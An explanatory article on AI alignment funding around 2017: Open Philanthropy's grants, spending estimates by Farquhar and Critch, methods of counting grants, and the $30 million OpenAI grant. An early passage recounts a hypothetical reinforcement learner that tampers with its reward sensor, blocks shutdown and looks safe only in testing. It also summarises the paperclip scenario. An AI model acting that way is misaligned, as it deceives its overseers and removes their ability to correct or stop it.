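# Philanthropic funding for AI alignment around 2017

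## Background: alignment research, its funders and how grants are counted

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In 2017 the field was still small, with a few charities, university centres and company teams working on it. Outside the companies, the money came mostly from donations. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A few other wealthy people and a larger number of small donors also gave.

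Estimates of funding for 2017 depend heavily on what is counted. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of a small research group, forecast spending of about $10.5 million for the year. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI alone in 2017. The two figures are compatible because the forecast covers work done within the year and leaves out most of OpenAI's work, while the grant was a commitment over several years.

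### What the money paid for

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky illustrated the alignment problem with reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns through trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. His example was a DeepMind program that learned which controller inputs raised the score in Atari games and came to play many of them very well. A much better learner that was not confined to a video game could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, then preventing anyone from switching the program off or undoing the change. This would formally be a correct solution to the problem the programmers set, but probably not what they wanted. Karnofsky added that a system might discover the trick only once it had become quite sophisticated and had a lot of real-world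 data, so it could look safe in testing and go wrong in use.

Technical AI safety is a wider term than alignment. It covers research in computer science and mathematics that aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, including alignment, methods for detecting when a system's inputs no longer resemble its training data, and formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Researchers disagreed about where to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. Others preferred to study the machine learning systems that laboratories were already building, and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out an agenda for that work. Donors choosing between recipients were therefore partly choosing between these approaches.

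The field had no clear boundary. Many computer scientists worked on verification or on the control of automated systems for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, and some of their results might have turned out to be useful. AI Impacts left them out because their relevance is hard to judge and their budgets are hard to find, so its total is smaller than a broader definition would give. Its figures cover people who explicitly thought of themselves as working on AI safety, or whom others in the field identified as doing so.

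AI strategy is non-technical research on how governments, companies and society should handle advanced AI. Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to think through different scenarios, work out how governments and firms should react in each, and identify early signs of each. He was wary of funding such work carelessly, because people with grants to talk about the misuse of AI would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible. He feared that this could lead to premature regulation.

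AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities spending is money spent on extending them. The Atari player was a capabilities result, and most AI research in universities and companies was capabilities research. One laboratory can do both capabilities and safety research, which makes it hard to add up grants for safety. AI Impacts estimated that safety research at OpenAI and Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, amounted to between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time posts at the end of 2016. That was a guess based on hiring gossip, but even if it was several times too low, a gift to OpenAI for general support (money that the recipient may use for any of its work) would have paid for much besides safety.

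### From two institutes to a field

MIRI is the oldest of the recipients. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford University, followed in 2005. Timelines names Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, as key funders in those early years.

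As late as 2014 these two institutes did almost all the work in the field, and AI Impacts estimated that they spent a total of $1.75 million on it. FHI worked mostly on strategy. MIRI had a focused mathematical agenda that included little on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell look higher. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013 and revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014, or about $2.2 million together. AI Impacts counted only the share of an organisation's work that dealt with AI, so FHI's research on other subjects probably explains part of the gap. Another part may be the difference between MIRI's revenue and its spending. Even for two small institutes, the total varies by about a quarter depending on the method of counting.

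In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent with goals at odds with human interests. In one of his simplified scenarios, the managers of a factory give an AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell stressed that the danger in such stories comes from the AI very effectively pursuing the exact but flawed goal in its program, not from it misunderstanding anyone.

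New donors arrived soon afterwards, including Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, but it is harder to say how much of that growth the book caused. A conference on the subject in Puerto Rico and an open letter signed by prominent machine learning researchers also came in 2015, and GiveWell cited the letter as one reason to take the problem more seriously. GiveWell also recommended the book to its readers as the most detailed case for one particular risk, though it didn't endorse every argument in it. The book therefore reached the people who would soon be advising the largest funder, but they had already been discussing the topic informally for several years.

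By 2016, AI Impacts had counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes, most of them tiny. Funding in 2017 mainly involved seven groups, and their legal form affects how to read the figures.

MIRI was a charity. At the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, and was still the largest research group in the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, began in 2014 with volunteers. It passed Musk's donation on to researchers as grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), also a non-profit, started in 2017. It supported university groups and ran a grants programme with money from Tallinn.

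FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at UC Berkeley in 2016, were each part of a university. CHAI's head, Stuart Russell, co-wrote a leading textbook on artificial intelligence. Grants to academics tend to produce research slowly. AI Impacts estimates that the money usually takes several months to get through a university's administration. A new centre then has to find people to hire.

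OpenAI does not fit the usual categories. Its founding announcement described it as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" (OpenAI, 2015), with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. It aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, so it set out to build capable systems as well as to make them safe. As a non-profit, it could take charitable grants in 2017.

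DeepMind was a for-profit company owned by Google. AI Impacts thought DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical safety group after MIRI, with three to four full-time posts at the end of 2016, most of them only just filled. Because Google paid for these researchers, their cost belongs in an estimate of the field's spending but not in a list of philanthropic donations.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

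Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of all sizes. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving. GiveWell Labs formed a partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz, and the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It served a few very large donors and was more willing than GiveWell to act on debatable judgments where the possible benefit was great. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, announced that the project had separated from GiveWell on 1 June that year and become a limited liability company.

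Open Philanthropy employed the staff who investigated possible recipients and recommended sums, but it did not make grants directly. The money came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor can direct gifts. "Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant" therefore means that Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and another body paid it. Arrillaga-Andreessen (2015) found in a case study of Good Ventures that the foundation made $39 million of grants in 2014 without any full-time employees. The same grant can appear in the public lists of both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so adding the lists together could count it twice. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, but the older name fits the events of 2017.

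Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's grants programme in 2015 but made AI a major priority only in 2016. Karnofsky explained why in the post with the Atari example. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He expected the consequences to be good on the whole, but he saw some risk of a global catastrophe through misuse or accident and thought few other funders were addressing it.

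Karnofsky's longest-held doubt was whether money could do any good so early. The argument was that the methods behind transformative AI would differ so much from existing ones that technical safety work done now would almost certainly be irrelevant. He had once given this argument considerable weight. He came to give it less, partly because it is weaker if such AI arrives within two decades, the case that worried him most, and partly because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were open technical problems worth working on whatever the date. His remaining reservations included the possibility that the work would be futile and that Open Philanthropy might be listening to an echo chamber, since its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) already shared the concern.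 The circle was small, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on the cause at Open Philanthropy, had earlier worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI.

The bet Karnofsky announced was mainly a commitment of senior staff time. He saw few grants ready to make and was unsure whether any very large opportunities would turn up that year. He said he thought philanthropy was good at providing steady support over many years while institutions and fields grow. A funder with that view will tend to make multi-year grants, which are easy to miscount.

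### Counting a grant

A recommended grant is the full sum promised to a recipient, recorded in the year of the decision. A disbursement is the part the funder pays out at a given time. Spending is the money a research group uses in the year it does the work.

In a hypothetical case, a funder decides early in 2017 to give a new university centre $3 million in three equal yearly payments. The centre starts with one researcher and needs most of a year to recruit the others, so it spends slowly at first and is still using the money after the last payment arrives.

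| Year | Recommended grant | Disbursement | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 2018 | 0 | $1.0 million | $0.7 million |
| 2019 | 0 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | $1.1 million |
| Total | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

The columns have the same total over the whole life of the grant. For 2017 alone, the largest entry is fifteen times the smallest, although every entry is correct. In a fast-growing field with many new grants each year, the total of recommended grants will usually be much higher than spending. In 2020 spending is the higher figure, because the centre is at its busiest and a list of that year's new grants would not include this grant.

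Public records mostly give the recommended sum. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, for instance, lists each grant's award date and amount, so adding up a year's entries gives the amount promised that year rather than the amount spent. AI Impacts tried to count money when the work took place. For the grants that FLI awarded in 2015, it assumed that researchers spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. It based this schedule on aggregate data and warned that it would not hold for every grant.

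A pledge is even less definite than a recommended grant. OpenAI's founders and backers announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI said then that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. If the full $1 billion were counted under 2015, it would be far larger than any other figure in the field.

Regranting, the passing on of donated money to other recipients, can also inflate a total. Musk and Open Philanthropy both gave money to FLI, which used some of it to support SAIRC, a strategy research centre that AI Impacts treated as an FHI project. Adding together the donors' gifts, FLI's grants and FHI's budget would count that money three times. AI Impacts counted it once, under FHI, but acknowledged that it might have missed other cases because there was so much regranting.

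## How much was spent in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's share

Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Global Priorities Project, a research group within the effective altruism community, produced the figures on the AI Impacts website. He first published them on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog on 1 February 2017, and AI Impacts reposted them on 20 February. Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in March, so his forecast does not include the largest grant of the year.

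### Farquhar's count

Farquhar listed self-described or recognised AI safety projects rather than donors, and looked for each project's budget. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, he estimated the AI safety share from their mix of projects. His list for 2014 had two entries, $950,000 for MIRI and $800,000 for FHI.

He had no budgets for the company teams, so he estimated their spending from headcounts. He asked researchers at some of the companies, and others outside industry, how much of their time went on safety. He multiplied the number of full-time posts by $300,000, a very rough allowance for salary, overheads and computing power. One and a half posts at OpenAI came to $450,000 a year, and half a post at Google Brain to $150,000. He put DeepMind's team at $1 million for 2016 and $1.5 million for 2017.

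These are probably the least certain numbers in the count. DeepMind's three to four safety researchers would cost about $1 million over a full year, but most of them arrived at the end of 2016, so the cost for that year was probably well below that. The rate per head, however, may be too low. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese's survey of funders, last updated in January 2025, assumes a total cost of $400,000 for each DeepMind employee and $600,000 for each one at OpenAI. Pay may have been lower in 2017, but doubling Farquhar's rate would add about $2 million to his forecast for that year.

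The 2017 forecast includes 31% of the value of FLI's 2015 grants, or roughly $1.5 million, in line with his spending schedule. The grants went to about thirty university and non-profit projects. The total isn't very sensitive to the schedule. If the researchers spent 41% of the money in 2017, it would rise by about half a million dollars.

Sorted by type of work, his entries look like this, in millions of dollars:

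| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the entries | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 |
| Published total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |

The entries add up to his published totals for the first three years, apart from rounding. For 2017 they fall about $0.4 million short, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

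Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Farquhar attributed the 2015 growth mostly to MIRI and the first safety researchers in industry, and the 2016 growth to the FLI grants and further hiring by companies. He complained that non-technical work had not kept up with the rest of the field, probably because it is harder to specify and to train people for. His complaint fits the table's figures up to 2016, when strategy fell from almost half of all spending to less than a quarter. In the 2017 forecast, spending on technical work grows by only about a fifth, and most of the total increase comes from other categories.

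Part of that increase comes from how one organisation was counted. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, appears with $40,000 in 2016 and $1 million in 2017, though it had already spent $920,000 in 2015. Farquhar had no published figure for 2017, so he assumed $1 million, which he thought was probably too low. About a quarter of the apparent growth between 2016 and 2017 therefore comes from counting an existing organisation almost in full for the first time. Without CFAR in either year, spending would rise by about 45% instead of 60%. Whether to count CFAR at all is debatable, since most people would not call a reasoning workshop AI safety research.

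He described the 2017 data as "a very loose guess". The main unknown was how quickly the new university centres could hire, and he had not interviewed them about it. He estimated $500,000 each for CHAI, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a new ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The identical round figures suggest that he had little information about them. If they hired slowly, his estimates were too high. He also left out two sources of new money, FLI's next round of grants and the centre that the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning in Montreal.

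Better information is available for some of the forecasts. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017, close to the $2 million Farquhar expected. His forecast for FHI looks too high. He expected it to spend $1.3 million on its strategy work and another $0.5 million on the strategy centre SAIRC, but FHI's whole budget, which also covered subjects other than AI, was only about £1 million ($1.2 million) a year in early 2017. Either he expected very fast growth or some of SAIRC's money did not pass through FHI's accounts. But he left out the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge group, which spent perhaps £350,000 a year on AI.

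His forecast can therefore reasonably be read as about $8 million to $13 million. The lower end leaves out CFAR, reduces the figure for FHI and assumes slow hiring at the new centres. The upper end keeps all his entries and doubles the cost of industry researchers.

Even an accurate spending total would be an imperfect measure of how much research people were doing. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar estimated that such a move would raise the recorded cost of a lightly funded researcher about tenfold, though they might be doing much the same work as before. He acknowledged that a researcher might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind, but he did not assume so, and he warned against using the totals to compare company teams with groups such as MIRI.

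### Critch's tally of $9 million

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had helped Farquhar with his post, gave a lower figure. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, he put annual spending on alignment research at about $9 million. He counted $5 million for technical research across 24 projects and $4 million for related efforts, such as recruitment and qualitative studies, across 20 projects.

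Critch's post is undated, but in it he welcomed a new AI initiative by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. This appears to be the $27 million centre that Farquhar called "just announced" on 1 February 2017, so Critch most likely wrote the post in the first weeks of 2017.

Critch calculated his tally from Farquhar's database, so it does not independently confirm Farquhar's. The two totals differ by $1.5 million, and CFAR may explain most of the gap. Without CFAR, Farquhar's list for 2017 has 44 entries worth $9.1 million, the same number of projects as in Critch's tally and almost the same sum. The split between technical and related work differs slightly, so Critch may have sorted some projects another way or worked from an earlier version of the list.

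The money was spread unevenly. Critch gave a median of $100,000 a year for technical projects and $57,000 for related projects, while the averages were around $200,000 in both groups. A few organisations such as MIRI, FHI and DeepMind accounted for most of the spending, and the typical project could pay for one researcher or less.

Critch thought the total was far too small. World GDP was about $75 trillion, so $9 million was 0.000012% of it, and he asked whether even 0.1% of human effort would be unreasonable for a change as large as the arrival of machines smarter than people. He did not think money alone would solve the problem, but he predicted that spending would at least roughly double within one or two years. He also said that Farquhar's definition of alignment research was much broader than his own, so the total by his definition was below $9 million, though he did not say by how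 much.

### What Open Philanthropy recommended

Open Philanthropy's own figures for the year are much larger. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports that the organization recommended about $40 million in grants on the risks of advanced AI, including $30 million for OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research at MIRI, Berkeley AI Research (a laboratory at UC Berkeley) and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford University.

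This was a sharp increase. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk up to about September 2016 at around $7.5 million. A year earlier Karnofsky had expected the amounts for each of his main causes to stay broadly similar to those of 2016. Instead, AI received twice as much as criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare, which got about $20 million each, and well over twice the $15 million for biosecurity. Without the grant to OpenAI, AI would have received about $10 million, the least of the four.

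The individual grants were as follows. The last column gives the part of each grant that belongs to a single year.

| Recipient | Month of award | Recommended grant | Period | One year's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10.00 million |
| MIRI | October | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $0.60 million |
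| FHI | March | $1,995,425 | not stated | $0.76 million |
| UC Berkeley | October | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $0.36 million |
| Stanford University | 2017 | about $1,300,000 | 4 years (assumed) | $0.33 million |
| BERI | July | $403,890 | not stated | $0.40 million |
| Yale University | July | $299,320 | not stated | $0.30 million |
| Total | | about $41.6 million | | $14.0 million |

Most of these amounts come from the funders' announcements. OpenAI's yearly instalment of $10 million is in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017). Open Philanthropy gave MIRI three years of general support, after a single grant of $500,000 in 2016. It set its support for the Montreal institute, Bengio's group, at $600,000 a year because the professors involved thought that was the most they could use productively on safety (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*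 lists two gifts for one four-year project. The Stanford figure is the $6.5 million minus the MIRI and Berkeley amounts, and its four-year period is an assumption based on the other universities.

The two smallest grants paid for other kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explained that BERI would hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records the grant for Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who planned to spend part of the following year at FHI. The table counts each of these two grants entirely in one year, which gives the highest possible figure.

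The eight grants on the list total $41.6 million, slightly more than Karnofsky's round $40 million. He may have rounded down, or he may have assigned the FHI grant to a different year or cause, which would leave $39.6 million. A further $100,000 went to FLI in 2017, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists it under global catastrophic risks in general. CHAI is missing from the list because its main grant dates from 2016.

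### The grant to the Future of Humanity Institute

The FHI grant was the largest that Open Philanthropy made for strategy work that year. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the amount as £1,620,452, or $1,995,425 at the exchange rate then. FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1,327,000, and to spend the rest, roughly $760,000, on new junior staff. The total also included an earlier grant for hiring Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, so the part for salaries was not entirely for AI.

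FHI was funded mostly by academic grants, which are irregular and hard to predict. With reserves of a little over a year's costs, it could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, or promise existing staff that their salaries would continue between grants. £327,000 would have covered only about four months of its costs.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, based much of the case for it on FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. He considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. FHI also worked with DeepMind on technical safety, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions.

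The main argument against the grant was that doubling FHI's budget might add much less than twice the value. Much of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's, and his own research already had funding. More money would mainly pay for more junior researchers, and he gave them relatively little guidance. Open Philanthropy also worried that FHI had little policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology, though recent hires had improved this. It made the grant anyway, in part because FHI was one of the few existing institutions in AI strategy that could take money at once.

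### From $40 million to $10 million

Most of the difference between the two headline figures disappears once grants are counted by how much work they funded in 2017. This calculation requires several assumptions, and the result could be off by perhaps half a million dollars in either direction.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Grants recommended in 2017 | 41.6 |
| Remove OpenAI | −30.0 |
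| Remove FHI's addition to its reserves | −1.2 |
| Remove the later years of multi-year grants | −6.4 |
| Remove the part of the first year that falls in 2018 | −2.5 |
| Add 2017 spending from grants made in 2015 and 2016 | +1.3 |
| Open Philanthropy's money spent on safety in 2017, outside OpenAI | 2.8 |

OpenAI is by far the largest adjustment. The first instalment of its grant alone was $10 million, while Farquhar entered $450,000 for its safety work in 2017. The grant supported OpenAI as a whole, and Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art in AI research. Farquhar counted only the safety researchers, who would have cost less than $1.4 million at his rate even if their number had tripled after the grant.

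More of the $10 million instalment could arguably count as safety spending, because Open Philanthropy also obtained a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance, which a tally of researchers doesn't include. Counting all of it would almost double Farquhar's total for the year, to about $20 million, but would mean treating OpenAI's general research as safety work, which hardly anyone did.

Another $6.4 million was for the later years of the other grants. MIRI's $3.75 million, for instance, included $2.5 million for the second and third years. After these deductions, and excluding FHI's reserves, the seven grants outside OpenAI come to $4 million for a full year's work.

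The recipients did not have all of 2017 to spend the money, however. Counting from the month after each award, FHI had nine months of the year left, the Montreal institute, BERI and Yale had five, and MIRI and Berkeley had two. Assuming six months for Stanford, the seven grants would have paid for about $1.5 million of work in 2017. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, because new researchers rarely start within a month of an award and Open Philanthropy's paperwork also took time. Karnofsky had written a year earlier that months often passed between recommending a grant and completing it. His staff halved the average time to payment during 2017, but some delay remained.

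Recipients were also still spending older grants. If Farquhar's guess was right, CHAI spent $500,000, mostly from Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant. MIRI probably spent most of its $500,000 grant from the same year, say $400,000. Open Philanthropy says it also contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's first round of grants, and 31% of that is about $370,000. Together these add about $1.3 million.

The result of $2.8 million is consistent with Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million, since it leaves a plausible $7.7 million for other funders. Farquhar put spending by company teams at $2.1 million, most of it Google's. Much of the rest could have come from Musk, through FLI, and from the other donors to MIRI, CFAR, FHI and the Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon programmes. This consistency does not prove that the $10.5 million forecast was right.

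### Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy looks more or less dominant depending on which of these sums is compared with the other funders' money. The table uses $7.7 million for the other funders throughout, because nobody added up what they promised in 2017.

| What is counted for Open Philanthropy | Its total | Its share of all funding |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended grants in full | $41.6 million | 84% |
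| Recommended grants without OpenAI | $11.6 million | 60% |
| One year's part of each grant | $14.0 million | 65% |
| One year's part, without OpenAI | $4.0 million | 34% |
| Estimated safety spending in 2017 | $2.8 million | 27% |

The last row is the most consistent because it compares spending with spending. On that basis, Open Philanthropy paid for a little over a quarter of the AI safety work done in 2017. If its money also covered all of OpenAI's safety researchers, the share would be about 31%. The share also depends on Farquhar's uncertain forecast of total spending. Open Philanthropy's $2.8 million would be 35% of the total if the field spent $8 million, and 22% if it spent $13 million.

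The first two rows probably overstate Open Philanthropy's share, because they compare several years of its money with a single year of everyone else's, and other donors also made long commitments. Adding the $27 million for the MIT Media Lab's centre to the other donors' total would cut the share from 84% to about 55%. Whether to include it also depends on how alignment funding is defined. Farquhar noted that the centre's plans were still unspecified, and Critch welcomed the initiative but said it was not alignment research.

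Still, the commitments show how much future income the field could count on, which annual spending does not. A research group deciding in late 2017 whom to hire for the next three years would care more about promised money than about past spending. Farquhar had warned that many academic grants, including some of FHI's, would end in 2018 and that the field might face a sudden drop in funding. Open Philanthropy's new grants ran to 2020 and beyond, so its share of the field's secure income was rising well before its share of spending caught up.

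Counting only grant instalments and excluding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's share was about a third. This is perhaps the best single indication of how much of the ordinary funding for safety research it provided once the 2017 grants were running, though it is slightly too low because it leaves out CHAI and the other recipients of older grants.

### Later estimates

No later work has independently recalculated total spending for 2017. McAleese puts it at about $9 million and cites Farquhar's post, but the total published there was $10.5 million. McAleese's figure matches Critch's version instead.

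McAleese reports an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that donors in the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. 80,000 Hours took its data from Open Philanthropy's grants database, so the matching figure for 2017 is the $40 million that Open Philanthropy recommended, not Farquhar's $10.5 million, which would suggest a fourfold increase in two years. Measured by grants, funding hardly grew over that period if OpenAI is included, though it grew a great deal if OpenAI is excluded.

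McAleese's own figures come mostly from adding up grants. As of the January 2025 update, he put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million, or about $42 million a year if the period ends with 2024. By that measure, its giving in 2017 was about average. He noted that the yearly totals vary widely because Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years, such as a later five-year grant of $11 million to CHAI.

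A more recent compilation, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), also adds up the databases of the main funders. It counts grants that appear in two databases only once and adjusts for inflation, which makes it useful for long trends. It does not separate 2017 spending on AI safety from money promised for later years, and it leaves out companies' own research. Readers also warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 grants on global catastrophic risks, so recent entries may be less complete than those for 2017.

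Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, remains by far the largest funder. The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* credits it with about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or a little over 70%, though some money appears twice in that list.

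## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with its own proposal. Under the agreement it announced in March 2017, Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

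Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support instead of a grant for particular safety research projects, which it could have judged afterwards by the papers they produced. It gave up that control in exchange for a voice in matters outside the scope of a research grant, such as how OpenAI was run and how it raised funds.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, close study of the policy problems that AI might bring, and good basic research. His plans for the seat went somewhat beyond safety, because basic research at a laboratory like OpenAI was likely to make AI systems more capable as well as better understood. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as FHI.

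### The case for a partnership

Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI. Good Ventures repeated this expectation on its own page about the grant.

Open Philanthropy guessed that advanced AI would come from industry. It wanted to be close to organisations there that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed some of the best researchers, because it thought they would probably be essential to reducing the risks. It also argued that safety researchers would need jobs in industry if industry pulled ahead of the universities, and that a leading laboratory that took safety seriously would make the subject more respectable elsewhere and help shape the policy debate if transformative AI ever seemed close.

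OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted the description. A third organisation, a company called Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell whether it did. DeepMind had Google's backing, so it had no obvious need for a charitable grant and even less reason to offer a board seat in return. OpenAI was a young non-profit and had asked for a grant.

The size of the grant depended heavily on when transformative AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy reasoned that its work on AI would matter most if the technology came within 20 years, which Karnofsky considered at least 10% likely. In that case, it thought OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization" with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. If the technology took 50 years instead, other laboratories might have overtaken OpenAI long before, and much of the reason for the grant would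 disappear. Open Philanthropy accepted that risk because it was generally willing to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy also distrusted long-range plans because it found predictions more than ten years ahead very hard to make. It thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to many different situations, whereas a grant for one line of research would be useful only if that line turned out to matter. Open Philanthropy usually avoided supplying too much of any group's budget, but OpenAI had other large sources of income, so it was comfortable giving a sum that would have dominated the budget of MIRI or FHI.

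This explains why Open Philanthropy wanted a relationship with OpenAI, but it explains less well why the grant had to be $30 million. OpenAI had initially asked for research money, and a smaller grant might have bought much of the same access. Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise readers and offered a few notes on it, but said that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

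Open Philanthropy's reasoning about disagreement also made the grant a little too easy to justify. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought that this might reduce the risks or might increase them, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's position, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, though it expected that some might appear. It counted their shared values in favour of the partnership, but also their different starting assumptions, because these would make for productive discussion. If agreement and disagreement both favoured the grant, it is hard to see what OpenAI could have believed, short of outright indifference to safety, that would have counted against it.

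### Advisers and housemates

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its own technical advisers, and that both of them lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.)

These ties matter more because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories, and it discussed the grant with its advisers before going ahead. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI employees, though it is unclear whether they advised on this grant. The disclosure was two sentences long and mentioned no arrangement to keep them, or Karnofsky, out of the decision.

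The ties were less worrying for Open Philanthropy's technical judgement of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also talked to several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, and the field was so small that anyone well placed to judge OpenAI's research probably knew the people doing it. The technical judgement has also held up well, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers. The ties were more worrying for the judgement that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy and would make good partners. Outsiders couldn't easily check that, and people tend to be generous when they judge their friends' colleagues on such things.

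### OpenAI's donors and its accounts

As a charity OpenAI had to file public tax returns. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, part of a non-profit newsroom's database of such returns, gives the figures year by year. In millions of dollars:

| Year | Donations received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
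| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| Total | 133.2 | 107.8 | |

Nearly all of OpenAI's income in 2017 came from donations. About half of its spending went on pay, and another $7.9 million went on cloud computing. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, earned $748,908, and two other researchers earned more than $650,000 each. Each of the three earned more than the $450,000 that Farquhar had estimated for all of OpenAI's safety work that year.

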